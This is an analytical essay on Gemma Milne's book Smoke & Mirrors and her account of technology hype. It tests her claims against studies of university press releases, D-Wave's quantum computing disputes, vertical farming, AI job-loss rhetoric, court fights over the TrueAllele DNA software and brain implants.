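# Gemma Milne's theory of hype in Smoke & Mirrors

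## What Milne means by hype and why people produce it

*Smoke & Mirrors: How Hype Obscures the Future and How to See Past It* is a popular science book by the Scottish science and technology writer Gemma Milne, published by Robinson on 23 April 2020. On the publisher's page for the book, Hachette states the thesis strongly: hype misdirects crucial progress in science and technology, and can even derail it. Milne interviewed about 60 people for the book. Its nine chapters fall into three groups: food, cancer and batteries; fusion energy, space and quantum computing; and brain-computer interfaces (devices linking a brain directly to a machine), artificial intelligence and the search for life beyond Earth.

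Milne began the project irritated by hype. In an April 2020 interview with Response-ability, she recalled five-minute startup pitches that misled conference audiences and headlines announcing that robots would steal people's jobs. The people she interviewed felt much the same. When she asked them to define hype, most complained about it instead, and she came to think that complaining was a poor starting point.

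Milne's own career had taught her how useful hype can be. She started out in an investment bank, in the department that sells a company's shares when it first lists on a stock exchange. "It's a hype job," she said in an interview for the FUTURES Podcast, *How Hype Obscures the Future w/ Gemma Milne*. At the advertising agency Ogilvy she worked on the American Express account and then in corporate innovation, where she scouted startups and advised clients on which ones deserved their time. She said many clients cared more about being seen as innovative than about innovating. Ogilvy shut the innovation department in 2016, and she kept attending the same pitches as a freelance journalist. Chemistry World's review of the book adds that she has helped venture capital firms find promising technologies and advises the European Commission on science funding.

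### Three kinds of fooling

Milne told the FUTURES Podcast that hype is a tool for getting a message across through exaggerated publicity, or advertising. In "Uses (and abuses) of hype", her essay in the collection *Fake AI*, edited by Frederike Kaltheuner (2021), she argues that exaggeration inflates expectations and stirs excitement or fear, and that people in that state give a claim their attention without examining it.

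Milne's definition of hype varies. She told Response-ability that hype is simply publicity, and that science therefore needs it. Hardly anyone would object to publicity. She relies on this broad meaning when she defends hype as necessary, but when she warns about hype, she means publicity that exaggerates. Her theory can be tested against evidence only if hype has this narrower meaning.

Milne uses a magic show to distinguish hype from lying. People who buy a ticket have agreed to let the magician fool them. Fooling people without their agreement is lying, which for Milne includes fake news and deliberate disinformation. Hype can produce what she calls accidental fooling, where a speaker exaggerates to get noticed, without meaning to deceive, and someone further along takes the message as fact. The essay lists what can go wrong along the way: the spread of the message, its language and the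 culture that receives it.

In the 2021 essay, hype is instead compared to the magic show itself, and it becomes lying once people forget that it is entertainment. The earlier comparison is better, because someone scrolling past a headline about a cancer cure hasn't chosen to watch a show, and because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knew when making it, not on what the listener forgot.

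Even the earlier version doesn't account for how a speaker's knowledge changes over time. A founder may exaggerate innocently, see newspapers print a false account, and then keep quiet because it brings in investors. By then the fooling is hardly accidental. Milne makes roughly this complaint about the quantum computing company D-Wave, and she says speakers owe the public a correction when people misread them. So calling the fooling accidental excuses only the original exaggeration, and nothing after the speaker learns how others have understood it.

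### How a claim inflates

Milne describes the growth of an inflated claim in pieces, mostly in the FUTURES Podcast interview, and the pieces fit into an order.

Hype starts when people blur what a project hopes to achieve with what it can do now. "Imagine a world where" introduces a vision, while "We have built something that does this" is a claim about the present, which a single failure can refute. Milne doesn't object to ambition as long as the speaker makes clear which is which. Making this clear can draw criticism. When she advertised her own book on Facebook, she wrote that she had wanted it to do certain things, and a commenter replied that she should have tried harder.

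Next, the speaker puts the claim into a story with one problem and one solution: so many people suffer from this, and our product fixes it. Such stories work well for raising money, but they leave out what Milne calls the system: the supply chains, costs, rules and side effects on which the solution depends. Milne gave an example of a system story when the podcast's host cited the empty toilet paper shelves of spring 2020 as proof that a rumour can make itself true. She replied that people stuck at home were using toilet paper there that they would otherwise have used at work, that offices buy in bulk from different suppliers, and that supermarkets had not planned for the switch. She did not deny that people were panic buying, but she said it did not explain everything.

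The headline then adds emotion. Milne learned from advertising that people spend a lot of money and research on wording that moves an audience, and she thinks readers forget this when the subject is science. Finally, readers pass the message on, often without opening the article. Companies pass messages on too. On the London Underground, Milne once saw a startup's poster whose only endorsement was the word "Astounding", credited to Forbes, a magazine she writes for. The poster didn't name the writer or the article, and she began to worry about what companies might excerpt from her own articles.

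One episode from the pandemic shows most of the sequence happening without anyone acting in bad faith. As Milne tells it, Oxford researchers posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, in late March 2020. It suggested that over half the population might already have caught the coronavirus. The Financial Times put the figure in a headline, and politicians and the public took it up. A week later the newspaper printed a letter in which epidemiologists and other professors disputed an assumption behind the number, and people turned on the scientists. Milne thinks science worked well when the preprint was posted and corrected, and that the trouble came when a provisional result reached readers who did not know what a preprint was.

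Milne thinks deep tech, meaning technology that rests on difficult science or engineering, is especially prone to hype. At conferences she asks who plays five instruments, and perhaps one person raises a hand. When she asks who has an opinion on the new Beyoncé album, hands go up across the room. People are willing to judge music without being musicians, and cars and pollution without knowing how an engine works, but they feel unqualified to doubt an article on quantum computing, so they challenge its claims less. Hype also depends on how much people talk about a field. Asked which of her nine fields was the most overhyped, Milne picked AI because people talk about it more, while the exaggeration around quantum computing still reached a fairly contained audience.

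### What each group gains

Milne argues in the 2021 essay that attention is scarce and that anyone who needs it has a reason to exaggerate. Startups want investors to notice them. Researchers want better-funded laboratories, and their universities want to climb the league tables. Charities and campaign groups need donors, and established companies need clients. Good employees also prefer to join something that sounds important.

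The motives of investors and journalists are harder to identify. The essay lists investors both among the people hype confuses and among those complicit in it, but doesn't say what they gain from it. Milne's first job suggests that people who already own shares benefit when the next buyer is excited. For journalists, the essay points to insecure working conditions, and in interviews Milne adds that many people who write about science love it, so their first impulse on meeting a discovery is to believe it and tell others. She told Response-ability that writers are not exempt from the book's message. *How far should we go?* (2020), a review in The Spectator Australia, applied that point to Milne herself, quoting her description of people in the commercial space business as "incredible trailblazers".

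Milne thinks the institutions around these people make matters worse. Academics must publish to advance, competition for funding keeps growing, and the culture equates attention with worth. This leads her to claim that hype creates value "regardless of the substance behind it". A promise can attract real money and recruits even if the product never works.

Milne argues that snake oil, her term for products whose makers cannot support their claims, is an "inevitable by-product" of hype. If a loud claim attracts money regardless of the evidence for it, a seller with no evidence can make the same claim, and buyers have no easy way to tell the two sellers apart. She concludes that honest people who exaggerate help create the conditions in which dishonest ones thrive. She thinks the amount of snake oil depends on how far everyone else lets hype go unexamined.

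The essay gives no example, but another contributor to Kaltheuner's collection does. In January 2017 James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, received a press release for the world's first toothbrush with artificial intelligence. It recorded when, where and for how long its owner brushed, and gave advice that required only a stopwatch. The makers had announced a nearly identical product in 2014 and called it "smart". The main change since then was the label "AI", which researchers elsewhere had made valuable and a toothbrush company could use for free. Vincent wrote a short post with "claims" in the headline and quotation marks around "AI", but afterwards doubted that either had helped.

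### The missing press offices

Two reviewers doubted that the book delivers its theory of hype. In a July 2020 review for popsciencebooks, the science writer Brian Clegg called it a set of well-argued polemics about nine fields and "not primarily about hype". He found only a couple of pages on hype in the 33-page food chapter, and he could not find university press offices, which he considered among the worst offenders, even in the index. The Spectator Australia's reviewer objected that Milne asserts the hype without showing it, because the people responsible stay "invisible, unnamed and not even quoted".

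Milne has a partial defence against Clegg's page count. If the way to correct a simple story is to explain the whole system, then thirty pages on how farming works serve that purpose, and Chemistry World singled out the battery chapter for this kind of analysis. The defence doesn't answer the criticism about press offices. A theory of why people exaggerate needs to say who does it and at what point, and other researchers had published an answer for university science six years before the book.

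Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with the resulting news stories, of which there were 668. They counted a text as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article by giving readers stronger advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying results from animals or cells to humans. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis on 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

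| Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it, 2011 | News containing it when the release did / did not, 2011 | Releases containing it, 2014–15 | News containing it when the release did / did not, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% / 17% | 51% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 27% | 82% / 16% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% / 10% | 21% | 72% / 9% |

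The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in the news held up for causal claims and for animal research. It disappeared for advice, probably because a press officer who added a sensible warning, such as not to eat too much chocolate, was counted as exaggerating. Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the releases, though releases are a main source of science news.

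The problem persists. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 press releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts, and judged 39 of them more deterministic than the corresponding paper's abstract. Their measure is crude because it scores single words, so "increase" counts as causal language even where the sentence reports only an association.

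Milne traces hype from speaker to headline to reader, but these findings show that much of the exaggeration in health news enters earlier, in press releases that universities wrote and scientists approved. Sumner and colleagues blame journalists' lack of time and competition between universities, much the same pressures that Milne blames. The evidence on motive is mixed. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) believe that most exaggeration is unintentional, which would fit the idea of accidental fooling. But in a preliminary survey for the 2014 study, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases had claimed more than they thought justified.

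The evidence casts some doubt on Milne's account of what people gain from hype. Among press releases from 2011, those with exaggerated causal claims got into the news 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The other comparisons in the two British studies had similar results. Bratton and colleagues concluded in 2019 that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit in coverage. That is a little too firm, because exaggerated releases made the news more often in all six comparisons, the margins of error allow for an advantage of 20 percentage points or more, and a Dutch study that they cite found exaggerated releases 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

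*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a direct test, with a trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. It suggested that randomly selected releases match their causal claims to the evidence or carry an explicit caveat. Releases assigned to match their claims made the news as often as the others, at 55% each. Of those assigned a caveat, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of the others. The result is weaker than it looks because many press offices already wrote cautiously without prompting, so the groups differed little.

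None of this refutes the claim that hype creates value. Every release in these studies was publicity, so they compare plain publicity with inflated publicity, and a university may want a release to do things that a count of news stories doesn't measure, such as please a funder. Health research is also easier to follow than fusion. But the studies suggest that some people exaggerate because they assume it works, and assumptions can change faster than funding systems. Bratton and colleagues looked at releases on correlational research whose journal articles had made no causal claim. The share with a causal overstatement fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first study appeared, though the pressure to publish had presumably not eased. The drop may be a coincidence, since a similar count for 2011 gave 19%.

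## How promises steer money in food, cancer, space and quantum computing

### Food

Vertical farms grow crops indoors in stacked layers, and their promoters often talk about feeding the world. Milne told the FUTURES Podcast in 2020 that they were actually "getting expensive salads to people who live in cities". She divides new farming technology into products for the hungry and products for comparatively wealthy people. Companies selling either kind use the same slogan, so an investor or a voter can't tell from it which kind the money will pay for.

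The podcast's host, Luke Robert Mason, objected that vertical farming was 120 times more efficient than field farming, used less energy and saved fuel because nobody had to ship the food across the country. Milne at first denied that it saved fuel, since a lorry on a long trip runs more efficiently than a small van stopping and starting in a city. She then said that it depends on the journey, which is easier to defend because neither of them had figures for a particular route. On efficiency, she asked what the farms were efficient at. She said they grow salad greens well but not potatoes, so the world still needs fields and lorries, and the soil keeps losing nutrients. She could also have pressed Mason on whether his figure measured the harvest per square metre of land or per unit of electricity, which he didn't say. A farm that stacks its crops can yield a lot per square metre while using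 a lot of power.

Milne accepted that vertical farming might do more in the future, but she objected to claims that it can already feed the world. Her objection would no longer hold if a vertical farm grew staple foods at ordinary prices.

She also claimed that investment in agricultural technology had risen sharply, but that most of it was going to Deliveroo, a British company that delivers restaurant meals, and to similar firms. She gave no figures. If she is right, the total for the sector is a poor measure of investment in farming. But the delivery firms may not have taken money away from farms, because someone who invests in Deliveroo wants a share of the takeaway market and might otherwise have backed a taxi app.

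Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, is hard to produce at scale. Chemistry World's review reported that the largest bioreactors, the tanks in which muscle cells grow, could feed only about 10,000 people a year. A city of a million would need a hundred of them. The reviewer for Delta, the news site of the Dutch technical university TU Delft, thought Milne should have avoided the subject. In *Looking beyond the hype*, he called lab-grown meat and plant-based burgers transition products, much like the BlackBerry phone.

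Milne is more forgiving when a company exaggerates to change what people eat. Burger King sells the plant-based Impossible Burger in the US. Milne called the product's name clever marketing to people who like burgers, and said one could argue that "we need to trick people" into changing their habits around meat. This is hard to reconcile with her magic show analogy, because restaurant customers haven't agreed to be tricked. It suggests she judges hype partly by whether she approves of the result.

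### Cancer

Milne sees a real case for hype in cancer research. Exciting stories about cures encourage people to donate to charities, make them glad when governments spend on research, and give politicians a reason to promise more. But she worries that if the public keeps hearing that the current methods will cure cancer, nobody will invest in better ones. She thinks overhyping does more harm than underhyping, which usually loses a field some support.

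She offered no evidence for that ranking, and lost support for cancer research also means lost research. Another difficulty is that excitement tends to gather around new methods. Milne named immunotherapy, which uses the patient's immune system against the tumour, as overhyped, and in the book she criticises coverage of sequencing, which reads a cancer's DNA. Hype may well have moved money towards both and away from older work, so while it can still narrow research, it doesn't necessarily narrow it to familiar approaches.

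The book calls sequencing "a brilliant innovation" with "flaws which rarely get any coverage". The Spectator Australia's reviewer used this passage to illustrate the complaint that the book doesn't name culprits. Jennifer Chubb of the University of York quoted it with approval in *Milne, Gemma, Smoke & Mirrors*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, and thought the book did examine who drives innovation. The Spectator's reviewer has the stronger case on sequencing, because the remedy depends on the culprit. A company that hides the flaws of its own test may need a regulator, while a journalist who leaves them out may only need more space.

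In the podcast, Milne was more specific about people who sell biotechnology. Many plan to patent a discovery, perhaps run a clinical trial or two, and then sell it to a large drug company that can afford the rest. Yet they tell audiences that they are going to cure cancer. "Well, you're not," she said. "You've invented something." She believes the investors who matter would respect the true story more. She may be right, but if honest pitches raised as much money, it would be hard to explain why so many founders hype.

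### D-Wave

The book does name culprits in quantum computing, despite the complaint that it names none. Delta's review shows that it takes on D-Wave, a company with Canadian roots now based in California. According to The Quantum Insider's *Interview with Gemma Milne, Author of Smoke and Mirrors*, the same chapter discusses confident talks that the technology entrepreneur Whurley gave at SXSW in 2018.

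Quantum computers use qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit holds one or the other. D-Wave's main machines are annealers, which suit optimisation problems. The user encodes a problem with many variables in the qubits, which then settle towards their lowest energy state. That state gives the best solution. Gate-model machines, the other main design, run sequences of operations on their qubits and can in principle handle a wider range of tasks.

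Milne says D-Wave first exaggerated to get attention, which she is willing to call responsible. Then, she says, reporters got the technology wrong, and the company benefited from their errors instead of correcting them. The investors and customers it attracted enabled it to build something closer to what it had promised. Delta's reviewer summarised the book's account similarly, saying that D-Wave's claim to have a working quantum computer may have been incorrect but drew enough venture capital for the company to build something that resembles one. Milne gave the podcast no example of an article that D-Wave had left uncorrected, so that claim rests on her word.

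In March 2025 a team led by the D-Wave scientist Andrew King published a paper in *Science* on simulating magnetic materials with the company's Advantage2 processor. D-Wave's press release said that a classical supercomputer would need nearly a million years for the job, and more electricity than the world uses in a year. The company's shares rose 10% that day. Scientific American's *For Quantum Computing, Pressing the Advantage Is a Risky Proposition* reports that two other teams had posted challenges within the previous week. One did similar calculations in two hours on a laptop. The other showed how to do in a few days a calculation that D-Wave's paper had estimated would take a supercomputer centuries. King replied that neither team had covered all the problems and sizes that his team had.

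Giuseppe Carleo, who co-wrote the second challenge, thought the physics was good but objected to the claim of beating every classical method, which is very hard to justify because nobody can try them all. He also complained that the media eagerly report breakthroughs but barely cover refutations. He predicted that no leading journal would publish a rebuttal of D-Wave, but by May 2026 researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York had published a paper in *Science* suggesting that classical workstations could reproduce such calculations. Quantum Computing Report covered both the paper and D-Wave's detailed reply. D-Wave (2026) called it "inaccurate" to say that anyone had overturned its result, and argued that the classical method doesn't scale to the hardest cases.

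D-Wave can quickly correct, at length, an error that would hurt it, and Milne is asking companies to do the same with errors that help them.

D-Wave also makes claims about the present. In a promotional letter, it told businesses that the value of quantum computing was not 15 years away but "happening right now", and offered them a framework that "deflates the hype". In Milne's terms this is a claim, not a vision, and customers can test it. Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm betting that D-Wave's shares would fall, said in April 2025 that many customers it interviewed had seen "zero benefit". D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, told Edwards (2026), in *D-Wave CEO shrugs off short attacks*, that the report was full of misstatements and had quoted someone whose employer wasn't a customer. D-Wave counts more than 100 paying customers, including Ford and BASF. Both sides had money at stake,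 and the number of customers doesn't settle whether they benefit, because a customer may pay for an experiment that never proves useful.

D-Wave's promises have helped it raise enough money to keep operating while its sales cover little of its costs. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $7.4 billion, although its revenue over the latest nine months on record was $22 million. By November the shares had lost more than half their value over the year (Thoelcke, 2026, *D-Wave and Rigetti Are Down Big This Year*). The third-quarter figures come from Moadel (2026), in *D-Wave Quantum Falls 7% on Wider-Than-Expected Loss Despite Revenue Beat*. Revenue was $4.51 million and operating expenses were $55.9 million, so sales covered about a twelfth of the costs. But D-Wave still held $503.4 million in cash and securities, enough to cover about nine quarters of those expenses. The money would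 last longer in practice because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Bookings for the first nine months had risen to $37.4 million, more than half of it from one machine for Florida Atlantic University.

Milne said in 2020 that D-Wave had needed the attention to create something useful, "depending on how you analyse it". Both her judgement and its qualification have held up. D-Wave has found buyers for a machine that does respectable physics, but other researchers still dispute that it outperforms ordinary computers.

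### Whether success excuses the hype

Mason used cases like this to defend hype. A deep tech company needs years of funding before it can prove anything, and investors won't pay for that unless something excites them. If the excitement brings in the money to build the machine, the original claim looks more premature than false. Mason compared this to a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank is short of cash leads depositors to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

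A prophecy of a bank run can fulfil itself because belief alone can cause one. Building a quantum computer also depends on physics, which enthusiasm cannot change. D-Wave acknowledges the risk in its annual report, warning shareholders that its technical roadmap "may never be achieved".

Milne agrees that hype can give a company more time. One of her replies is that people would surely notice something transformative, such as fusion energy, if its inventors had proof to show them. This doesn't answer Mason, who was asking how to pay for the years before the proof exists. Milne concedes that funding is hard to find at that stage.

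Milne does better when she asks whether hype is fair. She compares it to a placebo, and when Mason remarked that placebos work, she answered, "so does hype". She still leaves open whether using it is ethical. The comparison makes hype look fairer than it is. A patient who believes in a sugar pill gets any benefit of that belief, but when an investor believes in a startup, the startup gets the money whether or not the investor profits, and the investor bears the loss if the technology fails.

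Mason's other example was Elon Musk, whose announcements can raise the value of his companies and so help to pay for the things he has announced. Milne called Musk's approach "highly immoral". One of her reasons, the treatment of workers, has little to do with hype. She also said that the people in his companies do the real work, that their expertise might do more good elsewhere, and that stock market value is different from value in the world. D-Wave's valuation in February 2026 illustrates the last point. But Baratz said openly that investors are "making bets" on who will capture a market that could be worth between $200 billion and $1 trillion, and people who know they are betting have, in Milne's terms, bought a ticket to the show.

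Milne accepts that someone who thinks Tesla and SpaceX are good for the world could consider Musk's methods justified, and she treats the Impossible Burger in roughly the same way. She wants everyone to be able to join that debate. She also thinks it unfair that a good speaker has more say over the future than a good engineer or doctor who speaks badly. This is her strongest argument, because it applies even when the promise comes true.

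### Showing an opportunity cost

Milne's best-known reply to the defence of hype is opportunity cost, meaning what the money, talent and attention given to one project could have achieved elsewhere. She asked what else D-Wave's investors could have put their money into. She also asked whether funding is a zero-sum game, but left the question open.

To show that hype made the world worse off by attracting money, Milne would have to show that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere and done more good there. With private investors, it is usually impossible to know either of these things. In March 2020, Milne told The Quantum Insider that hype had "spurred investment" in quantum computing and could perhaps now die down a little. Her interviewers replied that the field had raised little compared with AI, and that they wanted more. If hype brought in money that would otherwise have gone into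 property, other quantum researchers lost nothing by it.

D-Wave's competitors may even have gained. Its announcement in March 2025 also lifted the shares of several of them, including IonQ and Rigetti, whereas one would expect those shares to fall if investors were dividing a fixed sum among quantum companies. In January 2026, D-Wave itself put money into the other main design, the gate model, by buying Quantum Circuits, a company that grew out of Yale University, for $550 million. A critic who thinks investors should have backed gate-model machines from the start would have to take that purchase into account.

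The argument is stronger where a budget is fixed. Milne told Response-ability that opportunity costs become serious "if and when that funding isn't infinite". A public agency that ranks applications can name the project that just missed out, and researchers can later compare what it achieved with what the funded projects did. D-Wave may soon belong in such a comparison, because it has signed an agreement for up to $100 million under the CHIPS Act, a US law that subsidises the chip industry. That money would come from taxpayers, who, unlike shareholders, didn't choose to invest in the company. Moadel reported that D-Wave had received none of it by the end of September 2026.

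Other harms are easier to document because they don't depend on what might have happened. Batteries are the book's main example. An investigator can record the conditions at a mine without knowing what investors would have funded instead. Chemistry World's reviewer praised Milne for following the battery supply chains and showing how the demands of climate, human rights, geopolitics and economics conflict.

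### Space, fusion and the next slump

Milne thinks the exciting stories about space hide a business that already works. People talk about hotels, asteroid mining and settling Mars, while companies earn their money by building and launching satellites, selling communications and analysing data. She said in 2020 that Musk made money in space this way too. The book quotes an enthusiast who suggests that asteroids hold endless supplies of the resources people fight wars over, an idea Milne called ridiculous. Mason had met startups that displayed posters of beautiful space laboratories but planned to sell a patent to NASA or SpaceX. Milne did not much mind the plan, but she objected to the lack of openness about it.

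Readers disagree about whether the space chapter is too negative or too enthusiastic. Milne said that the most common complaint from space lovers is that she is too negative. The Spectator Australia's reviewer thought that she hyped the industry, and quoted her as saying that it could "democratise space in a way never seen before". She wrote that it had the "potential" to do so, which marks the sentence as a vision and satisfies her own rule. But "never seen before" sounds like advertising, and the reviewer was right to object.

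Milne also warns that unmet expectations could put research into "another slump", perhaps for a decade or permanently. The same reviewer applies this passage to fusion, space and quantum computing. The warning complicates the defence of hype as a way to gain time, because one company can spend the money now and leave the whole field, including researchers who never exaggerated, to face disappointed investors.

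Quantum computing is an early test of whether the slump Milne feared will happen, and the results so far are mixed. D-Wave's shares rose in March 2025 even though other scientists had already challenged its claim. They fell by 9% on 6 August 2026, when the company missed analysts' revenue forecasts, according to KTMC (2026), a law firm representing investors who are suing D-Wave for allegedly overstating its prospects. D-Wave's investors seem to have cared more about missed sales than about disputed physics. Rigetti's shares fell along with D-Wave's in November, so disappointment can spread between companies. But a company with half a billion dollars can keep doing research through a bad year on the stock market, and a slump would have to outlast that money to stop the work.

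Fusion aims to produce energy by joining atomic nuclei. Delta's reviewer wrote that Milne's chapter on it, however nuanced, might amplify the hype simply because nobody knows what will become of the technology. But uncertainty alone doesn't make a chapter hype, and he pointed to no exaggerated claim in it. He makes a better argument at the start of his review, that readers tend to remember a spectacular example and forget the careful explanation after it. In the podcast, Milne herself gave fusion as an example of something "properly transformative".

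## How hype shapes public debate and policy on AI and brain implants

### Who takes the job

Milne thinks hype distorts arguments as well as budgets. Her main example from AI is the warning that robots will steal people's jobs. When the FUTURES Podcast asked whether AI was out to do this, she laughed and said no. A robot doesn't decide to replace anyone. "Corporate executives are making active decisions" to use automation instead of people, she said. She meant this as a plain fact, and someone could equally praise those executives for saving money and freeing people to do more creative work.

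Milne argues that people who blame the robot end up discussing robot rights, the nature of creativity and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines escape human control. She enjoys those conversations, but she thinks they crowd out others about retraining, taxes, corporate power and a universal basic income. She also thinks they bring about the feared loss of control in a more ordinary way, because nobody holds the people building the machines to account.

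Milne gave no evidence that one conversation displaces the other, and one may sometimes lead to the other. Someone who fears that machines will take jobs, for example, has a reason to want a basic income or a retraining scheme.

Milne's argument about blame is stronger. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) discusses a February interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would absorb white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months, including those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. Ten days earlier, he had warned against overhyping AI. In his forecast, he attributed the job losses to AI and left out the employers who would buy it and dismiss the staff.

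Milne's correction identifies executives as the people who acted, but it doesn't establish that any automation took place. In *Is AI killing jobs or are CEOs using it as an excuse?*, Koetsier interviewed a commentator named Elgan, who accuses many companies of "AI washing", or blaming layoffs on AI so that cost-cutting looks like innovation. If he is right, some executives who say they replaced people with machines only cut staff, so readers still need to ask whether software now does the work.

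### The robot tax

Milne uses the robot tax, an idea she thought came from Bill Gates, to show how wording steers policy. Taxing robots instead of people sounds attractive, but the idea sounds like a punishment for success when she describes it as the government taxing, and in effect fining, innovative companies for automating quickly and efficiently.

The company pays in both versions, because a robot owns nothing, and it may recover some of the money through higher prices or lower wages. Milne's rewording is no more neutral than the original. "Innovative" and "fine" favor the company, while "robots" leaves the company out. It would be plainer to say that companies should pay a tax on machines that replace workers. Voters could then ask which machines count and who would bear the cost.

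Milne, who sides with employees, concluded that people on that side should say "tax robots" but never that robots are stealing jobs, as a tactic to nudge others towards their view. This advice is hard to reconcile with her complaint about blaming machines, or with her view that hype has no place in regulatory debate. She was similarly forgiving of the hype about the Impossible Burger.

### Robot dogs, Sherlock and Watson

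Chubb's review concentrates on the AI chapter. It begins with Boston Dynamics' robot dogs, which Milne calls "increasingly and eerily life-like". She points out that people code and choreograph the movements, and that the dogs "aren't doing these tricks of their own volition". The dogs can look for hazards on building sites, but the public sees something closer to magic. Milne describes the technology of the time as narrow and limited, and says that for now "humans are the ones in control". She complains that headlines about losing control leave questions about biased data unexamined.

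Milne then discusses machine learning systems whose decisions nobody can readily explain. She argues that people can't consent to a decision if they don't know how and why it was made. She also suggests that people blame the technology because they find it hard to believe that humans who care could have caused the harm. To counter this, she proposes remembering that people are Sherlock and AI is Watson, "only assisting, not driving, and never the one to blame".

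The comparison is a little awkward because Watson is a doctor, and readers could certainly blame him for a bad diagnosis. It also combines two separate ideas. Whether AI only assists depends on what the technology can do and how people use it, but who should answer for its results is a moral and legal question that better technology doesn't settle.

### A conviction and its source code

One case in the chapter shows what is at stake when outsiders can't inspect a company's software. According to The Spectator Australia's review, a 19-year-old from New York City went to prison for 15 years after AI analysed the DNA on a gun. The company refused to reveal the source code because this would endanger its profits, and the reviewer concluded that the code was off limits "even to the US legal system".

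The age, charge and sentence match those of Frank Thomas, who was arrested in Syracuse, New York. ProPublica's *Where Traditional DNA Testing Fails, Algorithms Take Over* reports that police tried to stop a car without headlights in August 2014. Two people ran into a dark park, and the officers said they heard a shot. They caught nobody but found a loaded handgun carrying the DNA of at least four people. The county laboratory couldn't separate the mixed DNA, so prosecutors turned to the company Cybergenetics and its program TrueAllele.

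TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA data fit two explanations: that the suspect contributed to the mixture, or that an unrelated person did. Mark Perlin, the program's creator, testified that the ratio for Thomas, who owned the car, was 1.78 trillion compared with an unrelated African American person. This was the only physical evidence at the trial that connected Thomas to the gun. The figure assumes that the program modelled the mixture correctly, so it doesn't mean that the chance of a mistake was one in 1.78 trillion.

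At Thomas's trial, Perlin argued that the code was unnecessary and irrelevant. The commercial reason for secrecy seems to come from another defendant's appeal, in which a Pennsylvania judge wrote that the company could not market TrueAllele if it were available for free.

Seven weeks after the book came out, the appeal court in *The People of the State of New York v Frank Thomas* reversed Thomas's convictions for reckless endangerment and menacing an officer. Neither officer had seen him brandish or fire a gun, and police had found no bullet or casing. The court upheld his conviction for possessing the weapon, the charge the DNA supported, and did not discuss the software. Cybergenetics' own summary, *People of New York v Frank Thomas Jr*, still states as fact that Thomas "fired into the night" and leaves out the appeal.

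In 2022, New York's highest court considered the secrecy of the program's code in the murder case of John Wakefield. His lawyers argued that the program was the real witness against him and that he had a right to confront it. DiFiore, writing for the court in *The People v. John Wakefield*, rejected this argument. She reasoned that nobody can cross-examine source code and that Perlin had testified in person. Her reasoning is close to Milne's principle that people must answer for machines, but here it helped a company keep its code secret. Judge Rivera wrote separately that the trial court should not have admitted the results without independent access to the code. She still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, a conclusion that would have been harder to support in Thomas's case.

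A federal appeals court also refused to order disclosure in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, noted that the defence already had TrueAllele's algorithm, a log of code changes, and a computer for testing the program on about 27,000 DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run five unrelated programs on the same evidence and got similar ratios. Greg Hampikian, who leads the Idaho Innocence Project and has used TrueAllele to help exonerate people, made the same case to ProPublica, saying that Microsoft doesn't publish Excel's code either, but anyone can test whether it works.

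Inspecting code is still useful when software has been tested. A court-ordered review of New York City's own DNA program found a serious flaw, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). By then, defence teams in two cases had also gained access to TrueAllele's code. They were first allowed to read it on an iPad, taking notes with pen and paper, and then won a copy they could run. Perlin estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish it.

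It may have been more useful for Thomas to ask how the program performs on DNA mixtures like the one from the gun. In 2016 a White House advisory council found that studies had validated such software only in certain circumstances, such as mixtures of three people's DNA. Cybergenetics counts five people in the mixture from the gun. His lawyers could have raised this without seeing the code. No defendant consents to the prosecution's evidence, so they needed to be able to challenge it more than they needed a chance to consent to a decision.

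### Brain implants

Milne begins her argument about brain-computer interfaces with two science-fiction devices she would love to own: the gun in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that makes its target understand how the shooter feels, and the socket in *The Matrix* that lets people learn anything. She thinks companies such as Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, appeal to these wishes to be understood and to be capable of anything. She contrasts these companies with medical work that restores what people have lost through illness or accident, which she said had already done amazing things.

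Milne worries that people might not be free to refuse the wished-for version of an implant. Nobody has to have an email address, she told the podcast, but it is difficult to take part in society without one. In the book, she makes the same point about the internet and asks when an implant would feel more like "a requirement" than a choice. She also imagined a student sitting an exam with months of extra learning from an implant. Only some people could afford the device, and the company selling it would probably collect users' data.

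An email account takes a few minutes to set up, but an implant requires brain surgery, so the pressure to get one would have to be far stronger or the procedure far easier. The pressure wouldn't have to reach everyone, though. If one employer preferred applicants with implants, its applicants would face Milne's question even if most people had never considered getting one.

Milne would rather companies kept to medicine, and she objects to the assumption that non-medical uses are inevitable. Mason, the podcast's host, replied that exploring brain implants teaches researchers about the body and brain. He added that his friend Nigel Ackland, an amputee, objects to people who have already suffered a traumatic injury becoming fodder for innovation. Ackland's point complicates Milne's division between medical and non-medical uses, because companies learn how to build implants for everybody else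 by working with the patients who need them. A device that lets a paralysed person type by thought is medical, but much of its engineering could later be used in products for healthy people.

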